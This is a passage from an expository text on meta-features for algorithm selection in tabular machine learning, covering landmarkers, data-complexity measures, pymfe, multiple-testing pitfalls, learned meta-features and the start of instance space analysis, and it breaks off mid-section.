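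A landmarker's error rate also depends on how it is tested. On the tiny dataset, a single split at 3.5 has an error rate of 12.5% when tested on the rows used to choose it. Leave-one-out testing, which hides each row in turn and refits the tree, gives 25%. With 5 hidden, the other rows separate perfectly between 3 and 4, so the tree wrongly puts 5 in class 1. With 4 hidden, they separate perfectly between 5 and 6, so it wrongly puts 4 in class 0. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the error is 0% if each row may count as its own neighbour, and 25% to 50% if it may not, depending on the tie-breaking rule. Pfahringer and colleagues found that the test procedure made little difference for a linear classifier and naive Bayes but more for a full decision tree. According to Rivolli and colleagues, studies rarely report which procedure they used.

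Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. In the table of loans, a landmarker that always predicts repayment has an accuracy of 95% without having learned anything. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on each class, is 50%.

Pfahringer and colleagues tested landmarkers on 216 artificial datasets generated from lists of if-then rules. They wanted to predict whether boosted trees or Ripper, an algorithm that learns such rules, would have the lower error. Each did better on half the datasets, so always guessing the same one would be wrong 50% of the time. When Ripper was trained to make this prediction from the landmarkers and a few counts, it was wrong 20.8% of the time. One rule it learned was to choose boosted trees if a single tree had an error of at most 9%.

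They also compared landmarkers with six information-theoretic measures on 320 artificial datasets with yes-or-no attributes, using ten methods of learning which of ten algorithms to choose. Eight of the ten methods made fewer errors with landmarkers. A single C5.0 decision tree, for instance, had an error rate of 24.2% with landmarkers and 34.2% with the information-theoretic measures. Combining both sets was worse than using landmarkers alone for eight of the ten methods. This is good evidence that landmarkers capture information the other measures miss, but artificial yes-or-no data may exaggerate their advantage. In another of their experiments, some artificial datasets followed parity rules, where no single attribute is informative, so measures of single attributes are bound to fail on them.

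Model-based meta-features also come from a quick trained model, usually a decision tree, but they describe its shape. One of them is

nodes per row = number of splits / n.

A large tree suggests a complicated boundary between the classes. To classify all eight rows of the tiny dataset correctly, a tree needs three splits and four leaves, so it has 0.375 splits per row. If the label of 5 is a mistake, correcting it reduces the tree to one split and two leaves. Noise can therefore make an unpruned tree large even when the boundary is simple. A tree also needs many small steps to follow a diagonal boundary that a linear model handles easily. Growing a reasonably balanced tree takes on the order of d × n log n time, about as long as computing a landmarker.

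### How entangled are the classes?

A dataset may be hard for every algorithm because of how its classes are arranged. In *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, Ho and Basu (2002) proposed measures of this difficulty, mostly based on the geometry of the boundary between classes. They distinguished three sources of difficulty. The classes may be ambiguous, so that no algorithm could tell them apart using the available attributes. The rows may be too sparse to show what happens in some regions. The boundary may also be complex, meaning that even its shortest description is long.

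Ho and Basu found that real problems had clearly different values on complexity measures from randomly labelled points, and that at least two independent factors affected difficulty. An earlier Bell Labs paper, *Complexity of Classification Problems and Comparative Advantages of Combined Classifiers* (2000), studied 437 two-class problems and reported strong correlations between such measures, including the length of the class boundary, and the accuracy of classifiers built from decision trees.

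The F measures ask how well single attributes separate the classes. For one attribute and two classes, Ho and Basu's F1 is Fisher's ratio,

(μ₀ − μ₁)² / (σ₀² + σ₁²),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means and σ₀² and σ₁² the variances within the classes. F1 for the whole dataset is the highest ratio of any attribute. In the tiny dataset, the means differ by 3.5 and both variances are 2.1875, so the ratio is 12.25/4.375 = 2.8. A high value means an easy dataset.

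Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *How Complex is your classification problem?*, redefined this and other measures so that a high value means a hard dataset. Their version is

F1 = 1 / (1 + max r),

where max r is the highest ratio of any attribute. Putting 2.8 into the formula gives 0.263, but this is not their F1, because they changed the ratio as well. Their r divides the variation between classes by the variation within them, both summed over rows. On the tiny dataset that is 24.5/17.5 = 1.4, exactly half of Fisher's ratio, as it always is for two classes of equal size. F1 is therefore 1/2.4, or 0.417.

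For a single attribute, this is the same number as Wilks' lambda, because the variation within classes and the variation between classes add up to the total. A list of meta-features can therefore contain the same quantity twice, under different names and in different families.

Lorena and colleagues also give an alternative formula for r but do not adopt it. As printed, it gives r = 5.6 and F1 = 0.152. It seems to contain a misprint, since it weights each difference between class means by the share of only one class. Weighting by the product of both shares, and counting each pair of classes once, gives r = 1.4 again. *Feature-based Measures*, in the documentation of another library, problexity, has the same 1/(1 + max r), so a user needs to check which ratio is used for r.

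F1 is quick to compute, taking time proportional to n × d, but it can make easy datasets look hard. If one class surrounds the other in a ring, their means coincide and F1 is 1, its maximum, although the classes don't overlap. F1 can also be high when a diagonal line separates the classes perfectly. A variant called F1v solves the diagonal case by projecting the data onto the direction that best separates the classes, but it takes time proportional to d³.

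F2 and F3 use ranges instead of means. In the tiny dataset, class 0 runs from 1 to 5 and class 1 from 4 to 8, so the ranges overlap between 4 and 5. F2 is the length of the overlap divided by the length of the whole range, which is 1/7 here. If there are several attributes, F2 multiplies their ratios together, which makes datasets with many attributes look easy. Twenty attributes that each overlap by half have an F2 of about one in a million, even if none of them helps to tell the classes apart. F3 is the share of rows that fall in the overlap, for the attribute where that share is smallest. Lorena and colleagues' formula counts only rows strictly inside the overlap, so F3 is 0 here, as if the attribute separated the classes. Counting the end points gives 0.25.

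The L measures test whether a straight boundary can separate the classes. Lorena and colleagues fit a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin. L2 is its error rate on the training rows, and L1 depends on how far the errors are from the boundary. On the tiny dataset the boundary is at 4.5, so both 4 and 5 are on the wrong side and L2 is 0.25, although a cut at 3.5 would make only one error. L3 is the same classifier's error rate on new rows, made by interpolating between random pairs of rows in the same class. If a class is curved, some of these new rows fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

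Fitting the support vector machine can take time proportional to n². The L measures are also unreliable on tables with few rows and many attributes. A straight boundary can separate 50 rows with 100 numerical attributes under almost any labelling, so L2 would be 0 even for random labels.

The N measures are about neighbours. N1 starts from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that links all rows:

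N1 = (rows on an edge that joins two classes) / n.

With a single attribute, the tree connects each value to the next. The edges 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6 join different classes. Four of the eight rows are on these edges, so N1 is 4/8 = 0.5. N2 compares each row's distance to the nearest row of its own class with its distance to the nearest row of another class. These distances add up to 10 and 14, so N2 is 10/(10 + 14) = 0.417. N3 is the leave-one-out error of the nearest-neighbour classifier, so it is also a landmarker.

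N1 can mislead because it depends on how the attributes are scaled and can be high even when a linear classifier makes no errors. For example, suppose a dataset has three rows of class 0 at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 0), and three rows of class 1 at (0, 1), (10, 1) and (20, 1). A horizontal line separates the classes, but every row's nearest neighbour is in the other class, so N1 is 1. If both attributes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in Lorena and colleagues' distance measure, most edges of the tree connect rows of the same class and N1 falls to a third.

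Most N measures also need the distance between every pair of rows, which takes computation proportional to d × n². GiveMeSomeCredit, the TabArena dataset with 150,000 rows, has about 11 billion pairs. Storing their distances at eight bytes each would take 90 gigabytes. Measuring a random sample of rows takes less computation, but it thins out the data and may change the result.

Concept characterisation is closely related to the N measures. It estimates how irregularly the class changes from one row to its neighbours. For each row, concept variation takes a weighted share of the other rows that have a different class,

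v(x) = Σ w(x, xᵢ) · [yᵢ ≠ y] / Σ w(x, xᵢ),

and averages it over all rows. Here y is the class of x, the bracket is 1 if the classes differ and 0 otherwise, and the weight w shrinks with distance. If the weight halves with every unit of distance, concept variation on the tiny dataset is 0.40, compared with an average of 0.57 for shuffled labels. Ideally the average would cover every possible row, which is infeasible, so in practice it covers only the rows in the table. The cost is again proportional to d × n². The usual danger is irrelevant attributes. They add random amounts to every distance until near neighbours are no more alike than distant ones, though a decision tree might ignore them.

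Lorena and colleagues cover 22 complexity measures, including some that describe the dataset as a network and some for class imbalance. They state that a higher value always means a harder dataset, but the imbalance measure C1 is an exception. It is the class entropy divided by its maximum, so it is highest for balanced classes, which they consider easier. On the tiny dataset, C1 is 1 and the other imbalance measure, C2, is 0.

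### Measures for numerical targets

None of these measures applies directly to regression, where there are no classes to separate. Lorena, Maciel and colleagues (2017) therefore designed counterparts in *Data complexity meta-features for regression problems*, which they illustrate with two datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two attributes. In the first, the target depends linearly on one attribute and the other is irrelevant. In the second, both attributes are irrelevant.

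| Measure | What it measures | One relevant attribute | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Highest correlation between an attribute and the target | 1 | 0.03 |
| C2 | Mean correlation over all attributes | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| C3 | Share of rows to remove until some attribute's correlation exceeds 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |
| L1 | Mean absolute error of a linear model | 0 | 0.26 |
| L3 | Squared error of the linear model on interpolated rows | 0 | 0.09 |
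| S1 | Mean difference in target between rows joined in the spanning tree | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| S2 | Mean distance between rows with adjacent target values | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| S3 | Squared error of a nearest-neighbour model | 0 | 0.18 |

The C measures describe correlation with the target. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks rather than values, and they ignore its sign. For example,

C1 = max |ρ(xⱼ, y)|,

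where ρ is the correlation between attribute j and the target. It takes little more than sorting each column, but it misses any relationship that rises and then falls. If the target is the square of an attribute that runs evenly from −1 to 1, C1 is about 0 even though the attribute determines the target completely.

Pure noise has a C3 of about 0.6 rather than close to 1, because removing the 60% of rows that fit worst is enough to produce a correlation of 0.9. A C3 of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the attribute explains the other 40% of the rows.

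The linearity measures L1 and L2 average the absolute and squared errors of a linear model, while L3 tests it on interpolated rows, as in classification. The smoothness measures ask whether similar rows have similar targets. S1 is the counterpart of N1:

S1 = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ|,

summed over the edges of the spanning tree. It has the same cost, proportional to d × n², and the same weakness to irrelevant attributes.

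A high L1 or S1 can mean that the target follows a complicated pattern or no pattern at all. Lorena and colleagues tested how well their measures tell patterns apart, using 3,000 artificial datasets generated from straight lines, curved polynomials and sine waves. Most measures separated most pairs of patterns when the data had no noise. With noise, the linearity measures and most smoothness measures gave overlapping values for all patterns, but C1, C2 and C3 still separated most pairs.

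The measures that rely on a linear model gave sine waves higher difficulty scores without noise than with it, probably because Lorena and colleagues rescaled every target to run from 0 to 1 after adding the noise. A few extreme values widen the original range, so rescaling shrinks the errors on typical rows. A meta-feature that depends on the target's range can therefore fall while the prediction problem gets harder.

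### From many values to one

Many measures give one value per attribute or per pair of attributes, so their number differs between datasets. Bioresponse, a TabArena dataset with 1,776 attributes, has nearly 1.6 million pairwise correlations, while credit-g, with 20 columns besides the target, has at most 190. Rice's mapping needs the same list of meta-features for every dataset. Rivolli and colleagues therefore define a meta-feature as a measure followed by a summary function:

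f(D) = σ(m(D)),

where m calculates the values on dataset D and σ reduces them to a fixed number of values, such as their mean, spread or skewness.

The mean is the most common way to summarize a measure across a dataset's attributes, but it hides how the values vary, much as a mean score does on a leaderboard. For example, two datasets, P and Q, might have ten attributes each. In P, one attribute has a mutual information of 1 bit with the target and the others have 0. In Q, all ten have 0.1 bits. The mean is 0.1 bits for both datasets.

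| | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0 | undefined | 0.1 |

In P, a single attribute determines the class, while in Q an algorithm has to combine many weak attributes. The attributes' mean informativeness is the same for both. The standard deviation shows that the attributes of P differ, and the positive skewness shows that a few are much more informative than the rest. But calculating skewness requires dividing by the standard deviation, which is zero for Q, so skewness is undefined there and anyone using it has to decide how to handle missing values. Opposite values can also cancel out in a mean. Two attributes with skewness of 2 and −2 have a mean skewness of 0, the same as two symmetric attributes.

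Adding more summaries doesn't recover which attribute had which value. Suppose one attribute in a dataset is heavily skewed and another is the only informative one. In a second dataset, a single attribute is both skewed and informative, and the rest are neither. The two datasets can have identical summaries of skewness and of mutual information, but a method that handles skewed attributes badly would perform worse on the second.

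Summaries of single attributes also miss how attributes interact. Merris and Andersen illustrate the general problem with summary statistics using the Datasaurus Dozen, a collection of two-column datasets whose statistics agree to two decimal places but whose scatter plots look very different. They suggest capturing such structure with tensor methods, which keep data in arrays with several dimensions. Other researchers train neural networks to produce meta-features instead of defining them by hand.

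Rivolli and colleagues list twelve summary functions, some of which, such as quartiles and histograms, produce several values each. Applying even a few of these functions to pymfe's measures yields hundreds of meta-features, far more than the number of datasets in TabArena.

### One name, several numbers

The pymfe library grew out of an attempt to standardise these calculations. Rivolli, Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing classification datasets*, presented it together with a version for the programming language R, because they found many published studies impossible to reproduce or compare. Its 105 measures divide up as follows:

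| Group in pymfe | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 29 | skewness, Wilks' lambda |
| Complexity | 22 | F1, L2, N1 |
| Model-based | 14 | leaves, tree depth |
| General | 11 | rows, attributes, classes |
| Information-theoretic | 8 | class entropy, mutual information |
| Clustering | 8 | how compact and separate groups of rows are |
| Landmarking | 7 | best single split, nearest neighbour |
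| Concept | 4 | concept variation |
| Itemset | 2 | frequencies of values and pairs of values |

The complexity group follows Lorena and colleagues' definitions for classification, and the list includes none of the C and S measures for regression.

Sources don't always sort measures into the same families. Rivolli and colleagues' 2022 survey lists the distance between class centres under miscellaneous measures, while pymfe lists it under statistical ones. Rivolli and colleagues also report that two studies may claim to use the same group of meta-features but include different measures, or may give the same group different names. In October 2025, Merris and Andersen still found that meta-features tend to lack a uniform definition.

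The same measure name can also have different definitions. C1 is class entropy in classification but the highest correlation with the target in regression. Lorena and colleagues' survey of classification measures defines T2 as the number of attributes divided by the number of rows, while their regression paper defines it as rows divided by attributes. On the tiny dataset, T2 is therefore 0.125 by the first definition and 8 by the second. A high value means a hard dataset by the first definition but an easy one by the second.

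Data conversion may be a bigger problem because readers can't see it in a formula. Statistical measures accept only numerical attributes and information-theoretic measures only categorical ones, so most real tables need some conversion. Researchers can ignore columns of the wrong type or transform them, and Rivolli and colleagues found that they rarely report which they did. Nobody knows how much this affects the results. Three studies could correctly report the mutual information for the eight rows above as 0.19 bits, 0.55 bits and 1 bit.

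## How are a few meta-features chosen from hundreds?

Researchers can easily produce hundreds of candidate meta-features, but adding datasets is harder because every algorithm in the portfolio has to run on each one. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) still had 277 meta-features after a first round of pruning, but only TabArena's 51 datasets to evaluate them on.

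With so many meta-features and so few datasets, almost any result seems to have an explanation. A linear formula with 50 meta-features and a constant can normally match the scores on 51 datasets exactly, even if the scores are random, but it would be useless for predicting the score on a 52nd.

### Multiple testing

Suppose a researcher correlates each of the 277 meta-features with the performance gap between two models. With 51 datasets, a correlation above about 0.28 or below about −0.28 is significant at the 5% level. Even if none of the meta-features were related to the gap, about 14 of them (277 × 0.05) would reach significance by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

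The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/277, or 0.00018, and the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%. But a correlation then has to reach about 0.50 to be significant, so the test misses many real but weaker relationships.

Herre and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a small share of false discoveries. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

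p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m.

The first k results count as discoveries, of which no more than about 5% should be false on average. Each correlation also had to keep its sign in at least 90% of 500 random resamples of the datasets.

Herre and colleagues made six comparisons between models or families of models, and only two associations remained significant after correction. The gap between foundation models and other models correlated with the skewness of the attributes' entropies. The gap between TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 correlated with how well a typical attribute predicts another attribute. Both correlations were −0.51, with an adjusted p-value of 0.043. However, each comparison was corrected separately. Treating the three main comparisons as a single set of 831 tests would raise both adjusted p-values to about 0.06, just above the significance threshold.

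### Altering datasets on purpose

Even a correlation that remains after correction doesn't show what a meta-feature responds to. Large datasets may also have more classes or more missing values, and any of these could explain the correlation. In 2018, researchers who wanted to map classification datasets in two dimensions tried to avoid this problem by deliberately altering datasets.

The researchers began with 509 candidate meta-features and 12 conditions that they knew or expected to make classification harder. Four conditions concern the classes, which may be unbalanced, impossible to separate with a straight boundary, far from normally distributed, or different in their covariances. Five concern the attributes, which may be redundant, linearly dependent, on very different scales, of mixed types, or constant within a class. The other three are missing values, repeated rows and too few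 rows.

For each condition, the researchers altered a dataset to make it harder or easier in that one respect. For instance, to make the classes linearly separable, they used linear regression to fit a flat boundary, then relabelled the rows so that each side contained a single class. On the eight-row dataset in the previous section, the boundary falls at 4.5, so relabelling swaps the labels of 4 and 5.

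| Meta-feature | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| L2, error of a linear classifier | 0.25 | 0 |
| N1, share of rows on the class boundary | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| F1, overlap on the best attribute | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Mutual information, cut at 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mutual information, cut at 4.5 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Class entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness of the attribute | 0 | 0 |

L2, N1 and F1 respond to the change, while class entropy and skewness do not. Whether mutual information responds depends on where the attribute is cut.

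To tell a consistent response from noise, the researchers repeated each comparison. Their alterations were partly random, so the altered dataset varied between runs, but the original did not. To vary the original too, they removed one random row from it in each run and made the altered version from the remaining rows. They then used a t-test to compare the values from the original and altered versions.

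Testing 509 meta-features under 12 conditions takes 6,108 tests. At a significance level of 0.01, about 61 of them would appear significant by chance even if no meta-feature responded to any of the conditions. (The published figure is 123, about twice that.) The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.01/6,108, or 1.64 × 10⁻⁶. They calculated that 14 runs per comparison would give a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 3, apparently measured in standard deviations, at this threshold.

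They applied this procedure to six datasets and kept the 18 meta-features that most often ranked near the top. They then added 21 that earlier studies had used frequently, along with the complexity measures. Finally, they filtered the meta-features using the error rates of ten algorithms on 235 datasets, keeping those with an absolute correlation below 0.7 with the other chosen meta-features and above 0.3 with performance.

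Ten meta-features remained: the highest attribute entropy, the class entropy, the mean mutual information, the error of a single split, the spread of the weighted distances between rows, and the complexity measures F3, F4, L2, N1 and N4.

### How much do the alterations prove?

Altering a dataset can show what causes a meta-feature to change, which correlations can't. If a researcher changes only the class balance and the meta-feature's value shifts every time, the change in balance must be the cause.

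But statistical significance is easy to reach in this set-up. The original dataset varies only by one missing row, so its standard deviation is tiny, and a shift of three standard deviations may be too small to matter. More runs would lower the p-values without showing anything about other datasets.

The six datasets also cover a narrow range. None has more than 699 rows or 11 attributes, and two are cut-down versions of two others, with only two attributes each. The researchers argued that size should not matter, because they compared each dataset only with an altered version of itself, and that larger datasets would take too long. The first argument is plausible for a measure of class balance, but less so for measures based on distances, which behave differently when there are hundreds of attributes.

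The alterations also had little influence on the final choice. Only two of the 18 meta-features they produced, the highest attribute entropy and the spread of the weighted distances, are among the final ten. The other eight came from the lists the researchers added afterwards.

Another problem is that the researchers tested the ten meta-features on the same performance data, from 235 datasets, that the last filter had used. They predicted error rates with cross-validation, but every held-out dataset had already helped to select the meta-features. This probably did little harm, because with 235 datasets an irrelevant meta-feature has only about three chances in a million of reaching a correlation of 0.3 with a given algorithm's error. With 51 datasets, the chance would be about 3%, and about nine of 277 irrelevant meta-features would pass the filter.

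Duplicates may have mattered more, because datasets with missing values appear twice among the 235, once with the gaps and once with the gaps filled. If one copy was in the training data while the other was held out, the predictions would look more accurate than they would be for a new dataset.

### Redundancy, and how many to keep

Before testing anything, Herre and colleagues kept one meta-feature from each group whose members had correlations above 0.95 with one another. The 2018 procedure set the limit at 0.7. Two measures share about 90% of their variance at a correlation of 0.95 and about half at 0.7. The 0.7 limit gives a shorter, more readable list, but it can discard a measure that contains a good deal of separate information.

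Within each group, they kept the meta-feature with the fewest missing values. This rule is sensible, but it means the surviving meta-feature is best read as a representative of its group. The median correlation between attributes and the share of highly correlated pairs also survived pruning, and both are related to the meta-feature in their result for TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6. Both correlate in the same direction, at about −0.41, although neither is significant after correction. Redundancy among attributes probably describes the finding better than any one formula.

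Herre and colleagues tested this by altering data directly, which gives much better evidence than the correlation alone. They took an artificial task with three useful attributes and added many independent noise columns, which hurt TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6. When they made the noise columns near-copies of each other, most of the difference between the models disappeared.

It is less clear how many meta-features to keep for prediction. Herre and colleagues trained a model on all 277 meta-features to predict whether TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6 would do better on a held-out dataset. It was right for 23 of the 51 datasets. Always choosing the more frequent winner was right for 26, and using only the surviving meta-feature was right for 39. They acknowledge that the last figure is optimistic because they selected that meta-feature using all 51 datasets.

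Other studies found that a larger set of meta-features worked better. Alcobaça and de Carvalho (2025), in *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning*, used 157 training datasets to predict the scores of combinations of preprocessing methods and classifiers. Sets of one or five meta-features did poorly, and performance levelled off at about 25. *A meta-learning recommender system for hyperparameter tuning* (2019), on predicting when tuning improves support vector machines, reports that selecting a subset of meta-features made most of the prediction methods worse. Random forests, which both studies used, work fairly well even with many weak inputs. A short list is still necessary for a map or an explanation that people can follow, even if it reduces accuracy somewhat.

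### Undefined values and encodings

Some meta-features can't be computed for every dataset. Rivolli and colleagues note that the ratio of categorical to numerical attributes is undefined if there are no numerical ones, that one way of computing a geometric mean fails on negative values, and that the linear discriminant landmarker can fail if attributes are redundant. In Herre and colleagues' data, the lowest skewness of any attribute was available for only 42 of the 51 datasets.

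Five of the TabArena datasets have no skewness value because all their attributes are categorical, so leaving out datasets without one makes the suite more numerical. Herre and colleagues instead dropped every meta-feature with more than 20% of its values missing and analysed the rest on the available datasets. Rivolli and colleagues point out that a missing value can itself be informative, because some algorithms can't handle the kinds of data that cause it.

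Converting attributes to another type avoids some gaps, but the result depends on how they are converted. The 2018 researchers replaced category names with whole numbers and divided numerical attributes into ten intervals of equal width. *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes regression datasets prepared differently, with a yes-or-no column for each category, no missing values, and all attributes normalised.

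This can matter a lot for the regression measure C1, the highest correlation between an attribute and the target. Suppose a dataset has the same number of rows from the north, south and west, and the target is always 10 in the north, 30 in the south and 20 in the west.

| Encoding of the region | C1 |
|---|---|
| North 1, south 2, west 3 | 0.50 |
| North 1, west 2, south 3 | 1 |
| One yes-or-no column per region | 0.87 |

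The region completely determines the target in all three cases, but C1 ranges from 0.50 to 1. A rule learned from meta-features under one encoding may therefore fail under another.

Filling in missing values can also change a meta-feature. The 2018 researchers replaced each missing number with the attribute's average in the row's own class. If an attribute is pure noise and half its values are missing, every filled row in a class gets the same value, which reveals their class. The attribute's mutual information with the class then rises, even though its recorded values are unrelated to the class.

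### Do the values survive resampling?

A meta-feature is of little use if it changes greatly from one sample of the same data to another. Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) tested how stable meta-features are in *TabMF* by changing datasets in 19 ways, such as removing rows or attributes, adding noise and rescaling. They then used meta-features to find the five original datasets most similar to each changed one. With pymfe's meta-features, the right original was among the five 93% of the time on average, but only 73% of the time when three quarters of the attributes were missing.

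Hand-made meta-features are therefore fairly stable as a group, at least for recognising a dataset, though individual ones may not be. Some change is also appropriate, because a dataset that loses three quarters of its attributes may well suit a different algorithm, and a useful meta-feature should reflect that.

### Computing time

Alcobaça and de Carvalho measured how long pymfe took to compute five groups of meta-features on classification datasets from OpenML, most of which had between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. Simple counts took less than 0.00001 seconds. The median was about 0.0001 seconds for information-theoretic and model-based measures, 0.001 seconds for statistical measures and 0.1 seconds for landmarkers. The model-based figure seems too low to include the time spent growing a decision tree. The time for information-theoretic and statistical measures rose almost in proportion to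 the number of attributes.

A tenth of a second is negligible next to the time it takes to tune a model, but these tests did not include the complexity measures, many of which need the distance between every pair of rows. The 2018 researchers used no dataset with more than 11,055 rows, partly because computing 509 meta-features for larger ones would have taken too long. Herre and colleagues could not compute some computationally demanding meta-features for every dataset within their budget.

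Filtering meta-features by computation time can also remove useful ones. Alcobaça and de Carvalho discarded those with a median time above 0.1 seconds. The slowest measure they list is how well attributes predict each other, and Herre and colleagues found the median of this measure helpful for choosing between TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6.

### Difficulty and difference

No single list of meta-features suits every portfolio of algorithms. In the 2018 study, the ten meta-features predicted the errors of linear and quadratic discriminant analysis least well, and the researchers concluded that these two algorithms might need more meta-features. In Herre and colleagues' study, the two associations that passed the correction involved different meta-features, and neither meta-feature passed it in any other comparison.

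Predicting an algorithm's error is different from predicting which algorithm wins. Suppose the meta-feature N1 is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three datasets, where algorithm A has error rates of 5%, 15% and 25% and algorithm B has error rates of 7%, 17% and 27%. N1 correlates perfectly with the error of both algorithms, yet A's error is always two percentage points lower. A filter based on correlation with error would keep N1, even though N1 doesn't help choose between A and B. Herre and colleagues avoided this problem by correlating meta-features with the gap between models.

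### Does a landmarker explain anything?

Of the groups that Alcobaça and de Carvalho timed, landmarkers were the best predictors and the slowest to compute. However, a landmarker is a performance score, so using it to predict performance can be nearly circular. For example, the 2018 portfolio included a linear support vector machine, the kind of classifier that L2 usually relies on. If L2 predicts that machine's error, this shows little more than that the machine's training error resembles its test error. N4 raises a similar problem, because it is a nearest-neighbour classifier's error on interpolated rows and the portfolio also included nearest neighbours.

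When Kamel and colleagues predicted epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited capacity can extract from a dataset, they removed meta-features that might overlap with their estimate of it, which came from a logistic classifier. Predictions from pymfe's remaining meta-features had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the estimates, while predictions from the internal states of two tabular foundation models reached 0.74. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those models also use the dataset's target variable and are trained to predict it.

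Differences between landmarkers' scores are more informative than the individual scores. A single score mostly shows how hard a dataset is. But if a linear classifier is right 90% of the time and the best single split only 65%, the classes probably differ along a combination of attributes. This is a reason to expect other linear methods to do well and small trees to do poorly. Rivolli and colleagues call this approach relative landmarking, which uses the ranks, differences or ratios of landmarkers' scores.

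Someone who only wants to choose an algorithm needn't worry about the circularity, provided the landmarker is much faster than the algorithms it stands in for. An explanation, however, should be based on a property that a researcher can change separately, such as the number of noise columns, and changing it should affect performance as predicted.

### Learned meta-features

Researchers can train a neural network to turn a dataset into a list of numbers instead of selecting from hand-made measures. The network has to accept tables of any size, and its output must not depend on the order of the rows or attributes. Dataset2Vec, an early example, achieves this by processing each attribute value together with the row's target, then averaging the results over rows and over attributes.

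Dataset2Vec trains a network to tell whether two blocks of rows and attributes come from the same dataset. The network should produce similar numbers for blocks from the same dataset and different numbers for blocks from different datasets. This training does not require any results from learning algorithms.

De Bie, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution-Based Invariant Deep Networks for Learning Meta-Features*, developed a network called DIDA that compares rows in pairs. Its first layer replaces each row zᵢ, including its target, with

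(1/n) Σⱼ φ(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where φ is a small network that compares two rows attribute by attribute, adds up the results and takes into account whether their classes differ. This resembles the N measures, except that training determines what to compare. It is also as slow as they are on large tables, although the calculation can be limited to nearby rows.

DIDA correctly predicted whether two blocks of real data came from the same dataset 89.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Dataset2Vec. De Bie and colleagues also trained it to predict which of two settings of an algorithm would do better. For nearest neighbours, it was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for hand-made meta-features. For logistic regression, the figures were 89.8% and 86.4%. These are good results, but each comparison was between settings of the same algorithm, and the blocks had at most ten attributes and 900 rows.

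Choosing between algorithms has gone less well. The bachelor's thesis *Comparing traditional and deep learning-based meta-features for algorithm selection* (Hamza, 2026) used a pre-trained Dataset2Vec to predict which of five algorithms would be most accurate on a held-out dataset.

| Input | OpenML-CC18, 72 datasets | OpenML100-friendly, 54 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made meta-features | 52.8% | 63.0% |
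| Both | 47.9% | 59.3% |
| Dataset2Vec | 31.2% | 50.0% |
| Always the most frequent winner | 37.5% | 44.4% |

On OpenML-CC18, Dataset2Vec did worse than always guessing the same algorithm, and adding its numbers to the hand-made meta-features lowered accuracy on both suites. Hamza suggests the training goal is the cause, because two datasets can be similar in most ways and still need different algorithms. Training the network on algorithm results might help, but Hamza did not test this.

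Kamel and colleagues' TabMF, from October 2026, starts from a tabular foundation model instead of an untrained network. They added a component to TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 that condenses each model's internal state into one list of numbers. They then trained the whole network on artificial datasets, aiming, as with Dataset2Vec, to give similar numbers to different samples of the same dataset. Training each version took about 300 GPU-hours, but describing a new dataset takes only one pass through the network, which on large tables is much faster than computing hand-made meta-features.

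In the test with 19 kinds of change, the TabPFN version found the right original among the five most similar datasets 96.5% of the time, compared with 93.1% for pymfe and 75.0% for Dataset2Vec. When only a quarter of the attributes remained, the TabPFN version found it 93.7% of the time. Kamel and colleagues also used each method to pick three varied datasets out of 144, and checked whether ten classifiers ranked the same on those three as on all 144. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the TabPFN version and 0.78 for a random choice. Pymfe and Dataset2Vec did worse than random, at 0.71 and 0.65.

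None of their six main tests involved choosing an algorithm for a new dataset, so Hamza's result is still a reason for caution. TabMF's training may even hinder this use, because it rewards the network for giving similar numbers to samples of 500 and 5,000 rows from the same source, although the best algorithm for each may differ.

Learned meta-features are also hard to interpret. In Hamza's experiments, Dataset2Vec represents each dataset as 32 numbers, none with a name or a unit. A rule such as "use boosted trees if the 17th number is above 0.4" might predict well, but it wouldn't show what kind of dataset suits boosted trees. Researchers could alter datasets and see which numbers change, as the 2018 researchers did with hand-made measures, but a single number may respond to several properties.

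## How is a map of algorithm performance drawn, and what does it show?

The 2018 researchers drew a map of classification datasets by reducing 509 meta-features to ten, then condensing those ten into two coordinates, one for each axis. Each dataset is a point on the map, which is called an instance space, and datasets with similar meta-features tend to be close together. Colouring the points by an algorithm's error rate shows where the algorithm does well or badly.

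Kate Smith-Miles of the University of Melbourne and colleagues developed this method, which they call instance space analysis. According to a page on MATILDA, their online tool for drawing such maps, the early ideas date from 2007 and 2008. The method came from three papers between 2012 and 2015 on graph colouring, the problem of giving linked points different colours using as few colours as possible. The group has since mapped timetabling, forecasting, knapsack packing and many other problems.

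### From meta-features to coordinates

*Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, a 2022 tutorial by Smith-Miles and Muñoz, describes the current procedure. The procedure starts with two matrices. F holds the value of every selected meta-feature for every dataset, and Y holds the score of every algorithm on every dataset.

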